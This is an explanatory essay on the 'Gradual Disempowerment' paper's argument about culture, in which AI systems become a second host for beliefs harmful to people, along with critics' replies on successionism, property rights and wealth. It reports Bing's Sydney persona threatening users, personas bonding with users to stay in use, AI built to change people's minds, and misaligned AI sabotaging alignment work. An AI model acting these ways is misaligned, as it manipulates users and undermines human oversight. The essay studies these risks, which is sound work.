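# "Gradual Disempowerment" on culture and shared beliefs: the argument and its critics

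## What the paper argues about culture and shared beliefs

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society's main systems as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud set out the idea in January 2025 in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a long paper on the economy, culture and the state. That July, an eleven-page version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. A position paper argues for where a field should direct its attention, so the argument about culture rests on reasoning and examples, not experiments.

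*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that societies serve the people who live in them partly because people deliberately control them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because economies, states and cultures have never been able to run without human labour and thought. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep them alive, schooled and fairly content, even if its rulers care little for them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need gradually, as cheaper or better machine substitutes appear for one human role after another. Deliberate control would then weaken too, since people whom nobody needs have little to bargain with. AI researchers use "alignment" for the degree to which an AI system gives people what they want, and Kulveit and colleagues extend the term to whole social systems. In their lay summary of *Position*, they write that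 making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to keep the larger systems aligned.

"Gradual Disempowerment" counts beliefs, practices and values as culture, along with all art and media, including news. Because the definition is so broad, an argument that works for songs may not work for beliefs about medicine.

### Culture with people as its only carriers

In their argument about culture, Kulveit and colleagues draw on cultural evolution, a research field whose founders include Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) illustrates it with home cooking. A cook learns many recipes over the years, but most prove too fussy or too bland to make more than once or twice. Guests taste and ask about the few that become regulars, and each guest who tries one at home changes it a little. After some decades, a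 whole town may cook differently without anyone having planned it.

Researchers in the field call each recipe a cultural variant, meaning an idea, practice or value that competes with others for a place in people's lives. The cook who holds the variant and passes it on is its carrier, or "host" in Kulveit and colleagues' wording. Boyd and Richerson define culture as information that affects behaviour and that individuals acquire "from other members of their species", a condition nobody had reason to question until a few years ago.

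Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture used to spread only through people, and that this had two effects. It favored useful practices, because people who did well by them lived to teach them and attracted imitators. It also limited how much harm a practice or belief could do, without anyone having to design that safeguard. A recipe that poisons the cook does not spread far, and a creed that ruins everyone who adopts it soon runs short of believers. Kulveit later compared this to the limits on an infectious disease that kills its hosts.

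Culture's dependence on human carriers is a loose safeguard, though. It restrains variants that cut short their own spread, and these are far fewer than the variants that make people worse off. A belief that sends a nation to conquer its neighbours may spread very well, since much of the harm falls on people who never held it. In a passage quoted in *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Boyd and Richerson count the collapse of fertility in modern societies among culture's "spectacular maladaptations". Yet many parents of small families have exactly the number of children they want. What helps a population reproduce can differ from what people want for themselves, and the dependence on human carriers protects reproduction more directly.

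Hanson, whom Kulveit and colleagues credit as a forerunner, argues that cultures have been drifting into harmful norms for reasons unrelated to AI. He writes in *Our Big Oops* that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and war, famine or disease soon destroyed any that went badly wrong. Today, he says, a single elite culture sets norms almost everywhere, activists change them quickly, and "cultures hardly ever die anymore". If Hanson is right, AI would be removing a safeguard that was already much weaker. Its loss would therefore matter less, but there would also be less to prevent further drift.

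Some scholars doubt that culture undergoes selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin find no counterpart in culture to biological reproduction or natural selection, and they complain that the evolutionary scheme leaves out social power. The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects that people rarely copy one another in a strict sense. Someone who tastes a new dal and makes a good imitation at home has mostly drawn on what they already knew of Indian cooking. Kulveit and colleagues can accept Sperber's point and keep most of their argument. If variants recur because similar minds rebuild them in similar ways, then replacing some of those minds with AI systems will still change what recurs, wherever the systems' habits differ from ours. The complaint about power is harder to answer, because companies and governments decide much of what AI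 systems carry, and describing culture in terms of variants and carriers can obscure their role.

### What AI could take over

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is the first technology that could replace people in making, selecting, spreading and consuming culture. The printing press and television changed how culture spread, but people still created the works, chose which ones to release, and read or watched them.

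*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) anticipated this part of "Gradual Disempowerment". It argued that intelligent machines were already changing the variety, transmission and selection of culture at the same time. Its best evidence comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and in the second game it played a 37th move that it had calculated a human would play with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Professional play had barely improved between 1950 and 2016, but it improved abruptly afterwards, partly because players adopted AlphaGo's moves and partly because they began to find moves that neither people nor the program had played before.

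A machine can therefore add something new to human culture. In Go, though, people still chose what to adopt. They studied the machine's moves, kept the ones that won games and built on them. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, identify three conditions that govern how far machine discoveries influence the way people solve problems: the strategy must be non-trivial, people must be able to learn it, and it must bring a clear advantage. People apply the last two tests themselves, and while they continue to do so, they still select which machine discoveries spread. The 2023 authors accordingly expected a hybrid culture in which people also choose among machines. Kulveit and colleagues go further by asking what happens once a cultural variant no longer needs a human learner.

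Whether AI can play that part is in dispute. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises the view of Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, who class large AI models as a "cultural and social technology", closer to markets, bureaucracies and the printing press than to intelligent agents. On their view, a model reorganises what people have made and reproduces it with some loss. A press does not determine what its owner prints, so if AI were only a better press, the claim that it can replace human carriers would fail. The Go case counts against such a strict comparison, at least for systems that learn by trial and error. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with no human games and found both the known strategies and better ones. However, Go has an exact rule for who wins, which most of culture lacks.

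### Why people would hand over the work

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that an AI-run culture could arrive without anyone wanting it, because people have ordinary reasons to use AI, starting with cost. An AI companion is cheap, available at any hour, and able to discuss the same subject for as long as the user likes. It is just as easy to get AI advice on a lease or a rash, which used to require an appointment and a fee.

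*Gradual Disempowerment* adds that societies lack "cultural antibodies" against AI, meaning the protective habits and norms that develop through long experience of something harmful. Most adults know to discount an advertisement or a stranger's promise of quick riches, but few have had comparable practice with an AI companion that remembers what they confided last month. The paper also points to network effects, where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. Once friends and colleagues make their plans and follow the news through AI systems, someone who abstains misses part of the conversation. The lay summary of *Position* makes a similar point more harshly, warning that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose their place to those who give in.

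These pressures explain some parts of the handover better than others. It is easy to see why people would enjoy AI-made entertainment and let AI systems choose it for them. But it is less obvious why AI systems would become an audience themselves, and cheap companionship doesn't explain it. For that to happen, AI systems would have to read, judge and act on one another's output, as when one company's purchasing agent weighs a pitch from another company's sales agent. Whether AI systems become an audience matters because human taste keeps some influence over culture as long as the final audience is human, even if people write none of it.

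If the handover does go far, Kulveit and colleagues expect what spreads to change. A variant could flourish because AI systems readily reproduce it, even if it does nothing for people or harms them, since its survival would no longer depend on theirs. Brinkmann and colleagues describe a mild form of this in recommendation algorithms, the programs that rank posts and videos. Many of these maximise engagement for profit, and they can favour emotionally charged material, from which users learn that outrage is normal. People still do the clicking, but what they click on already differs from what they would endorse on reflection.

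Kulveit and colleagues also expect culture to evolve faster. AI systems can produce and compare variants much more quickly than any human community can. AlphaGo Zero, for example, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. This speed would be a problem even if human preferences still decided which variants spread, because protective norms take years of bad experience to form. If a society needed a generation to grow wary of one kind of manipulation, it would face the next kind before it had finished. Slow change under AI selection would be less alarming, since people would have time to see where it was leading and object.

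"Gradual Disempowerment" uses the example of Sydney to illustrate the change in what spreads. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that took on a persona called Sydney in long conversations, declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and threatened some users. People posted the transcripts, newspapers wrote about them, and Microsoft quickly restricted the chatbot. The text stayed online, where AI developers collect training data for new models. Later models could therefore learn the persona from these transcripts and articles, even though no developer had set out to teach it to them. Kulveit and colleagues see this as an early glimpse of a cultural variant that passes between AI systems.

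The Sydney case shows that a route exists, but it proves little else. People posted and reported on Sydney because they found it funny or frightening, so human selection was at work at every step before the training. Language models can also imitate Dracula, and nobody takes that as a sign that Dracula has escaped human culture. To show the change that the paper predicts, one would need a variant that spread because it suited AI systems, ideally one that people disliked or ignored.

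### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes of different severity. In relative disempowerment, people live well and keep producing culture, perhaps more than before, but have a shrinking share of influence over its direction. Most people might get their news and analysis from AI intermediaries that decide what deserves attention and how to frame it. Human writers would still write, but their work would reach the public mainly as raw material for summaries, and machines would increasingly produce the arguments that change opinion. The paper proposes ways to measure such a shift.

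"Gradual Disempowerment" compares the end state to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which survive beside a dominant culture and have little say over its direction. The comparison is useful because it shows that a culture can be alive, and matter greatly to its members, while others set the conditions it lives under. But it is a poor guide to how people would reach that state. Indigenous peoples lost their position through conquest, disease, the seizure of land and schools that punished children for speaking their own languages. They did not lose it by choosing to adopt convenient services, and the process did not leave them living well.

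Most people today have almost no individual influence over the culture they live in, and many would accept even less in exchange for better films and medical advice, so it is reasonable to ask whether relative disempowerment is bad at all. The case for concern is that the remaining influence works as insurance. People who are content with their culture don't need power over it, but if the culture starts to harm them, they may no longer have the power to change it.

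Absolute disempowerment is that later stage, when people can no longer understand, steer or benefit from the culture around them. AI systems might conduct public life through exchanges too fast, numerous or strange for anyone to follow, and the material that did reach people might serve some purpose other than benefiting them. The old limit on how much culture can harm people would no longer apply, because cultural variants would persist in machines even if people fared badly.

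Relative disempowerment requires only that easily observed habits continue, with AI doing more of the selecting and framing. Absolute disempowerment also requires that no one with the means to keep culture intelligible and useful to people manages to do so. Kulveit and colleagues defend this assumption mainly by explaining why the state, the most obvious candidate, might fail.

### Why the state may be a poor protector

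A government could require labels on AI-made work, restrict AI companions, or set aside public money and airtime for human artists and journalists. Kulveit and colleagues do not dismiss such measures, but they worry that using one social system to protect another shifts the burden onto the first. Culture might then stay aligned with what people want only as long as the state does.

The shift is especially risky for culture. Shielding citizens from harmful expression requires someone to decide which expression is harmful, and whoever decides gains power over what citizens understand, including about the government. Voters can correct a bad tax law because they can find out about it and argue over it, but a bad rule about what they may find out also makes itself harder to correct.

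Kulveit and colleagues expect states to need their citizens less in the same years, so a government might gain its greatest power over culture as its reasons to use that power well fade. The lay summary of *Position* gives the example of a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits instead of its citizens' labour. Such a state has little incentive to ensure that citizens have representation. AI could also give it "unprecedented influence over human culture and behavior", which would make it harder for citizens to organise against it. Companies that profit from replacing people would meanwhile spend some of their new wealth on influencing lawmakers and public opinion.

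This is a strong argument against ministries of truth but a weaker one against regulation in general, because rules differ greatly in how much discretion they give officials. A law that makes companies disclose when a customer is talking to a machine gives the government almost no say over what anyone believes, whereas requiring a licence for every AI system that discusses politics gives it a great deal. The argument also leaves room for protections that ministers don't control, such as independent courts, public broadcasters at arm's length from the government, or rules that let users take their data to a rival service. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these protections also depend on the state respecting them, and that an AI-funded state may stop doing so, but that answer relies on their argument about the state and adds nothing new about culture.

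### From influence to truth

Kulveit and colleagues ask whether culture gives people what they want and whether people can steer it. They say little about whether the beliefs in it are true, although their definition of culture includes beliefs and news. Truth is a separate question, because a community could have complete control of its culture and still be wrong about nearly everything, while one that took all its opinions from an accurate machine would be well informed but have no influence over its culture.

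Culture's dependence on human carriers never guaranteed that shared beliefs were true. One example is divination, the practice of reading the future or the unknown from bones, entrails or the stars. *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* (Hong and Henrich, 2021) treats divination as a technology for getting information that has persisted in many societies. It models how people can come to overrate divination's accuracy, for instance because they report its successes more often than its failures. The people who passed the practice on were seldom harmed by it enough to stop its spread.

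Where human culture tracks the truth, institutions are a large part of the reason. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, argue that cultural evolution can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds" through political, legal and scientific institutions that channel how people think together. Courts let each side attack the other's evidence, and scientists repeat one another's experiments. To draw a conclusion about knowledge from *Gradual Disempowerment*, one would therefore have to show that AI weakens these institutions, or that AI systems favour false beliefs over true ones when they choose what to pass on. Some of the paper's reasoning could support the claim about institutions, because cross-examination and peer review need people who can follow the evidence and have a reason to contest it. A public that receives its conclusions ready-made from AI systems may have fewer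 such people. But machines could also contest the evidence, and might do it better. People would then lose influence over what their society believes, even as those beliefs improved.

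## How the authors later argued that beliefs could spread without people

*Gradual Disempowerment* covers three systems, and readers have found culture the hardest to picture. Kulveit, who developed that part of the paper, has since tried to make it concrete. Kulveit's post *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, based on a talk, begins with a disaster in southern Africa.

In 1856 a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse had a vision that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise from the dead, bring better cattle and drive out the British colonisers. A cattle disease was already spreading through the herds, which made the prophecy easier to believe. By Kulveit's figures, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved. The survivors had to ask the colonisers for help. Nobody holds the belief today because,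 Kulveit argues, it destroyed the community that held it.

Diseases have a similar trade-off, because a pathogen that kills its hosts quickly has little time to reach new ones. Ebola kills so many of its hosts so fast that it spreads poorly. Covid killed millions, but most people it infected survived, and it spread worldwide. Kulveit thinks ideologies have faced the same limit.

The limit does not apply when a pathogen has another host. Nipah virus lives in fruit bats and kills around half of the people who catch it. Those deaths do not stop the virus, because it keeps circulating in the bats. Kulveit argues that AI systems could become a second host for beliefs, and that a culture spreading mainly among them could be "arbitrarily bad for humans".

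Culture that spreads through people must also take a form they can pass on. Kulveit observes that no cake recipe is millions of words long or written in the notation of quantum field theory, because nobody could pass it on. AI systems could exchange recipes of either kind, so people might become unable to read a machine culture well before it harmed them.

### An illustration with invented numbers

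A small calculation makes the effect of a second host easier to see. Let R be the number of new adopters that each carrier wins over in total, so that

R = b × T

where b is the number won each year and T is the number of years a carrier passes the belief on. Suppose b is 0.3. If carriers last 20 years, R is 6 and the belief spreads. If the belief ruins them within a year, R is 0.3. A hundred believers then win 30 more, who win 9, and the belief dies out after reaching about 143 people.

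A belief spreads when R is above 1, which here means a T of more than about three years and four months. Only the most harmful beliefs would cut their carriers' time below that. One that cut it from twenty years to four would still spread, with an R of 1.2.

If AI systems pass the ruinous belief among themselves with an R of 2, it survives whatever happens to people. If they also persuade 1,000 people a year, and each person who adopts it still wins over only 0.3 others on average, about 1,430 people will adopt it every year for as long as the AI systems keep it going. That total depends on how many people the AI systems persuade. Having AI systems as a second host explains why a harmful belief would persist, but not why people would adopt it from them.

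T can also fall because carriers change their minds. Anyone could check Nongqawuse's prophecy, and the ancestors did not come. The belief would probably have died out even if nobody had starved. An AI system that compared predictions with events would drop such a prophecy too, perhaps sooner than people would. Kulveit's argument is therefore more worrying for beliefs that events cannot refute, such as beliefs about what is good.

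### Glue on pizza

Kulveit gives a harmless real example of a belief circulating through machines. In May 2024 Google's AI began advising people whose cheese slid off their pizza to add glue to the sauce. The advice came from an eleven-year-old joke on the forum site Reddit. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing the article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue. The article had carried one AI system's output into the material that other AI systems drew on.

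Like the Sydney case, this one depended heavily on people, since one person invented the joke and another wrote it up. Unlike Sydney, it also shows how a practical test can be lost. A cook who tried the recipe would learn that it was bad, but an AI system has to work out from other text that glue is not food. Better models can do that easily. The loop is more dangerous where the text contains no correction, or where nobody can try the advice and see what happens.

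### Would such beliefs harm people?

Readers on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, doubted the step from "could be arbitrarily bad" to "will be bad". In the illustration, harming people stops slowing a belief's spread but does not speed it up, so AI systems would pass on ruinous and harmless beliefs at the same rate. Similarly, many bat viruses have never made anyone ill. One reader suggested that the ideas AI systems repeat most readily might be too strange to influence people at all.

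Kulveit's post partly answers this. It expects beliefs that lead people to spend their resources on spreading them through AI, and does not treat mass self-destruction as the most likely outcome. If followers paid for more computers, R among AI systems might rise from 2 to 3, and the belief would spread faster than rivals whose followers contributed nothing.

Duvenaud gave a different reason in August 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He argued that while people still hold votes or vetoes that matter, there will be strong selection for AI systems that change people's minds or somehow acquire votes of their own. Once people have lost that power, the pressure on them should ease, a step that Kulveit's version does not include. People might then keep a small niche in which AI systems make the culture they like, beside a far larger and faster machine culture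 that could crush the niche at any time.

Duvenaud's evidence is the attempted retirement of GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it planned to withdraw the older model, but so many users had formed intense attachments to it that the company backed down. Nobody had planned those attachments, but they led OpenAI to keep devoting computing power to the model. Duvenaud concedes that this was not disempowerment, since the users wanted GPT-4o and got it. The concession also matters for Kulveit's argument, because people pay for AI that does them good too. Competition for their money therefore favours harmful beliefs only where manipulation earns more than good service.

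Another reader pointed out that the Xhosa now number over nine million and are South Africa's second-largest ethnic group. Most of the world's ideas have never needed the Xhosa to spread them, yet the world's culture has not evolved to destroy the Xhosa. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects extinction by default, but it is only partly reassuring. People in Brazil or Japan need food, rest and healthy children just as the Xhosa do, so an idea that has served them well is more likely to suit the Xhosa too. AI systems have none of those needs. The Xhosa also suffered under a doctrine that others upheld. White South Africans maintained apartheid for over forty years while it mainly harmed black South Africans, whose labour the economy depended on. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, culture would not need people to spread ideas, and the economy would not need their labour.

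A further complaint was that writing on gradual disempowerment is short of concrete cases. Kulveit replied with a list:

- People come to see AI systems as their rightful successors and give them resources.
- They agree to "upload" themselves, meaning to have their minds copied into computers, without knowing what will follow.
- They "merge" with AI on terms that leave them as puppets.
- They plug themselves into machines that give constant pleasure, and stop caring about the world outside.
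- A culture that runs through AI gradually restricts their freedom in the name of preventing harm.
- An ideology announces that it has solved morality and asks them to sacrifice their resources for something fairly random.

The reader who had asked for examples found the list useful but still saw no special catastrophe in it. In each example, no AI system has seized power, elections continue, and people use what they own badly. To show how little that might matter, the reader imagined a future in which individuals own whole star systems. Amy leaves hers to a digital copy of herself, which alters itself until it wants nothing that she would recognise. Bob fills his planets with happy people. Charles rearranges his stars and supports a hundred times as many happy people as Bob. If value rises in proportion to the number of happy people, the gap between Charles and Bob is 99 times the gap between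 Bob and Amy.

That arithmetic assumes it is a loss whenever a happy life never begins, which many people would dispute. It also treats Amy as one owner among many, while Kulveit is describing beliefs that spread. If a few people gave everything away, their neighbours could see what happened and decide not to do the same. But few people would be left to learn from the mistake if one culture persuaded nearly everyone within a few years.

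### Votes, wealth and preferences

Kulveit argues that votes and wealth do not help people whose preferences have been captured, because culture shapes what people want. For example, people have put large crosses on Alpine summits three kilometres up, which no biological need explains. If a culture changed what people wanted, they could therefore keep all their rights and use them against themselves. Kulveit says that if the Xhosa had voted, for instance, they "would have voted to kill the cattle."

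That is probably true, but the Xhosa are an awkward example because nothing had captured their preferences. They wanted healthy cattle and an end to British rule, and they were wrong about how to get them. Good advice might have saved them, but it would do less for someone who had come to care more about the future of AI than about their own grandchildren, since that person might not be making any factual mistake.

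Changing what people want is not always capture, either. In the comments, Kulveit argues that AI would not need superhuman powers of persuasion, and cites as proof the philosopher Will MacAskill, who lacks such powers but whose ideas led a substantial number of people to give money and careers to unselfish causes. Many of them would presumably say that they had learned something. Telling capture from persuasion requires a standard, such as whether people would still approve of the change once they understood how it came about, and Kulveit's post doesn't give one.

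### Why successionism might spread

Kulveit expects the loss of influence to "probably feel fine", because people will develop a culture that explains why it is good. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, which Kulveit published in October 2025, describes how that could happen. Memetics is the study of how ideas spread, and successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be good, or at least acceptable.

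The explanation starts from how painful AI risk is to think about. Most people who build AI know the argument that it could escape human control, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Others grieve at the prospect of becoming obsolete, or have learned from centuries of rising prosperity to trust new technology and cannot reconcile that trust with the warnings. An idea that relieves this tension spreads more easily, whether or not it is true. Successionism does so by presenting humanity's replacement as progress and the people who build AI as heroes. It combines older elements, including disgust at human cruelty and the roboticist Hans Moravec's description of future machines as our "mind children".

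AI systems also play a part. Chatbot personas that claim to be conscious and bond with their users can gain the users' time and help, which keeps the personas in circulation. But companies often instruct their models to deny being conscious. Kulveit expects AI systems to end up spreading milder ideas, such as a partnership between humans and AI. The rest of the account concerns human minds. It explains why people might welcome a belief that favours AI, but doesn't explain how a belief could spread without people.

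Kulveit predicts that the tension will be strongest among those closest to AI development and will grow as more powerful AI approaches, so successionism should be most common among them. Reporting from 2026 fits this loosely. For Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also attended. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel it would be all right if humans did not survive, since AI had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Samuel calls the view highly influential, but the organiser, Dan Faggella, told a dissenting speaker that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

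Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. A lab employee quoted by Teslo called it "not my preferred outcome" but feared extinction more. Elon Musk's position is less clear. Samuel recalls that Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for opposing a takeover by digital minds. According to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Musk posted in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer. The AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines, but *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (International Business Times UK,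 2026) notes that Musk still voices concern about AI safety. It is unclear from the post whether people would survive.

How many people count as successionists also depends on how the term is defined. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term hides a wider group in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to supplant our species but want them to be transformed versions of people. Many in that group reject AI successionism. Even if AI staff hold successionist views more often than other people, Kulveit's mechanism need not be the cause, since anyone who already welcomed AI successors would have a good reason to build them.

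### Whether peaceful disempowerment could be good

Explaining why a belief spreads does not show that the belief is false. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that Kulveit could have written much the same post about AI safety, and that it is bad form to explain opponents' views by their psychology before answering their arguments. As an example, another reader cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy believing in AI risk because it makes them feel they have a momentous secret.

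Kulveit accepted part of this and admitted to similar concerns about beliefs in AI doom. In defence, Kulveit argued that successionism calls for a special explanation because it does not help anyone predict or build anything and almost no philosophers endorse it. That defence works only if the arguments for successionism are bad. An appendix to the post briefly argues that they are, on the grounds that most people want their children to inherit the future and that those alive today have no right to decide on extinction for everyone who might come after them.

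Those replies mostly don't apply to Matthew Barnett's case for peaceful disempowerment, because nobody in it has to die. Barnett made it on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, on the day that Kulveit and colleagues posted their paper there. He observed that the aristocracy lost much of its influence through the Industrial Revolution, and that few people regret this. Aristocrats did not have to become poorer, since the economy was growing, and everyone else mostly gained. Barnett argued that AI systems might likewise gain power through lawful trade while people stayed comfortable. If those systems have interests that matter morally, their gains count as well.

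Ian Turner, another forum member, asked what people would have left to trade. Barnett answered that they would own land, businesses and investments, and could live as retirees do now. He said the law would protect them, just as it already protects each individual from the far greater combined power of everyone else. Turner doubted that such laws would bind a superintelligence, just as chimpanzees could never have kept humans out of their forests by passing a law. He also asked whether AI systems would earn higher returns and eventually own everything.

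Both could be right about returns. Suppose, for illustration, that people and AI systems start with equal wealth, and that people's wealth grows by 3% a year while the AI systems' wealth grows by 10%. After fifty years, people are more than four times as rich as they were at the start, but they own less than 4% of the total. Barnett's case then depends on whether people are safe owning so small a share.

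Duvenaud uses the same aristocrats to argue that it may not be. They owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed the new wealth. As far as he understands, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. He imagines people living in luxury beside a machine economy that they neither run nor understand. Others might eventually see it as "criminally decadent" to spend an acre of land and its sunlight on a few human brains when the same resources could support millions of virtual beings with a better claim to moral concern. If that opinion prevailed, successionism would have weakened the property rights on which Barnett relies. An aristocrat's children could at least start a factory or marry into a family that owned one, but people could join the new elite only by merging or uploading, both of which Kulveit lists as things to fear.

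## The objection that people with money and truthful AI keep control of culture

Barnett's case for peaceful disempowerment relies on property rights, and Duvenaud fears that a hostile culture could weaken those rights. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, argues instead that if people stay much richer than AI systems, they will probably keep control of culture too. He describes the post as rough notes from a couple of days' work, but it drew detailed replies from Kulveit, Duvenaud and Krueger.

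### Who pays for culture

Davidson accepts that AI will probably make most of what people read and watch, but argues that producers will still need buyers. A film studio run by AI still has to sell its films, and if people hold nearly all the money, it will do best by making films that people like. Kulveit and colleagues list consumer choice among the controls that AI could weaken. Davidson thinks this control will stay strong as long as consumers have the money.

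Like Barnett, he expects people to go on owning land and companies after AI ends their wages, and owners would receive the income that used to go to workers. If AI systems earned wages, their number could grow until those wages barely covered the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people. To keep people from depending on a new handout every year, governments could give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns.

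Davidson also describes a possible replacement for the old limit on harmful culture. Some people will fall for AI-made entertainment that exploits their weaknesses, as he thinks already happens on TikTok, and they will visibly lose status and money. Others will choose culture that helps them flourish, and the next generation will copy them. An ideology that calls for human extinction could survive among machines, but few rich people would adopt it because they have a strong instinct to stay alive. People would also have some influence over the culture that AI systems make for one another, since they would rather pay for systems that leave them better off.

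He calls the paper's point about the old limit a great one, and agrees that very anti-human cultures could evolve if people had lost both their wealth and their legal protection. He also expects wealth to become highly concentrated, which makes his argument less reassuring for most people. If a few thousand owners did most of the spending, producers would have little reason to please anyone else.

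Davidson therefore concludes that some people would keep control, not that most would. He can imagine everyone losing power even after developers solve the technical problem of alignment, but he guesses, without a calculation, that this is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Krueger objected to the comparison, arguing that a risk can deserve attention even if others are larger, and Davidson edited the post to qualify his claim.

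### Where preferences come from

Kulveit's main reply, in the comments on Davidson's post, is that economists usually take people's preferences as given, but "to some extent culture is what the consumers are made of". If AI makes most of the culture, it will also shape the consumer demand that is supposed to restrain it.

Kulveit's example is political discussion on Twitter. Anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan often influence the American right, Kulveit says, although the people behind them have almost no economic power and live mainly on what they earn from their posts. They still influence the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer.

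Davidson answered that the comparison fails because people will own the AI systems that produce culture, and so will control its supply as well as the demand for it. He added that ideas that were bad for Musk have generally reduced Musk's influence. If an idea left Musk addicted to his phone, others would not copy it.

The example shows that wealth does not protect people from others' ideas. It is less clear that the posters changed what their audience wanted, since they earn money by attracting attention and may have learned what that audience already liked. Davidson's second answer also has a weakness. Musk was still the richest person in the world, so whatever harm the bad ideas had done him was hardly enough to put off imitators.

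Duvenaud responded to the point about ownership by asking why people already farm clickbait. The owners of a company that floods social media with bots want a return on their shares, and they don't have to like or even see what the bots post. Each owner controls a small part of the culture and has little reason to look after the whole. Culture could therefore get worse even if people owned every machine that made it. That would be a failure of human control and not yet a transfer of control to AI, but the possibility makes Davidson's first answer much less reassuring.

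Another problem with relying on people to copy those who flourish is that culture influences what counts as flourishing. For centuries, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet. The practice was visibly painful, but it improved a girl's chances of a good marriage, so other families copied it. Davidson's mechanism should work well against an addiction that leaves people poor and lonely, but less well against a belief that leads people to admire the harm it causes.

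They also disagreed about how fast values can change. Davidson said that radical cultural change often has to wait for the older generation to die, and that older generations might stop dying. Duvenaud replied that old people lose most of their influence well before death, once they leave work and fall out of touch, and that AI could put nearly everyone in that position. He added that mass immigration can change a culture without anyone dying, and that spending more and more time with AI systems would have a similar effect.

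### Kings and Voltaire

Kulveit also used the British monarchy to show how formal power can outlast real power. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them.

A reader objected that kings lost their power more violently than this suggests. Charles I was executed after trying to overrule Parliament, James II was deposed, and Louis XVI was beheaded in France. Later British kings, knowing what had happened to the others, gave up their remaining power when Parliament asked. The reader thinks this history looks more like a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by surrender in the rest.

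The same reader saw a second, lesser cause that fits Kulveit's argument better. Most people were commoners, so most of the best writers were too, and kings and aristocrats read their work. The court of Louis XVI, for example, read Voltaire even though it had plenty of money to spend on flattery. Some rulers were sincerely persuaded and gave up more than the fear of revolution required.

But the reader doubted that AI would repeat Voltaire's success. The court would probably have preferred an equally witty writer who took its side, and put up with Voltaire because none was available. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. Suppose groups favouring people pay for 1% of the AI systems that make content, and groups favouring AI pay for the other 99%. The two sides might still produce almost equally engaging work, and people could choose the side they found more appealing.

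A formula with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Let s be one side's share of all the resources spent on content, and let h be the share that would make its content half as engaging as content can possibly be. Then

engagement = s / (s + h)

If h is 0.1%, the smaller side reaches 91% of the maximum and the larger side 99.9%. A slight taste for content that favours people would make up the difference. If h is 10%, the figures are 9% and 91%, and only a very strong taste would be enough.

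The reader's hope is reasonable if perfecting engaging content takes few resources, which may well be true because people have limited attention. But the larger side could use its extra resources in other ways, such as offering free companions or buying prominent places in people's feeds. The hope also depends on people continuing to prefer content that favours them, however much they see of content that doesn't.

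The reader was also optimistic because Voltaire was right about a lot of things. If good arguments tend to win, AI systems will persuade people to give up power only when that is the right choice. The success of clickbait is some evidence against relying on good arguments to win.

### Truthful advisers

Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the people at the top would lose power. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and he puts the number of people who control them in the dozens. If developers solve alignment, each of those people could ask a truthful superintelligent adviser where current policies were leading. They would have selfish reasons to listen, and they are few enough to make a deal. At worst, he suggests, they could wait in a bunker while their AI delegates competed on their behalf, then take control of what the delegates had won.

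He also thinks that gradual problems leave time to respond. People could watch a slow loss of influence happen, understand it better than anyone can today, and use AI to help reverse it, whereas a coup may become apparent only when it is too late to stop. Companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. Slightly misaligned AI might then quickly become better aligned, unless it was sabotaging the work. Such sabotage would be the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

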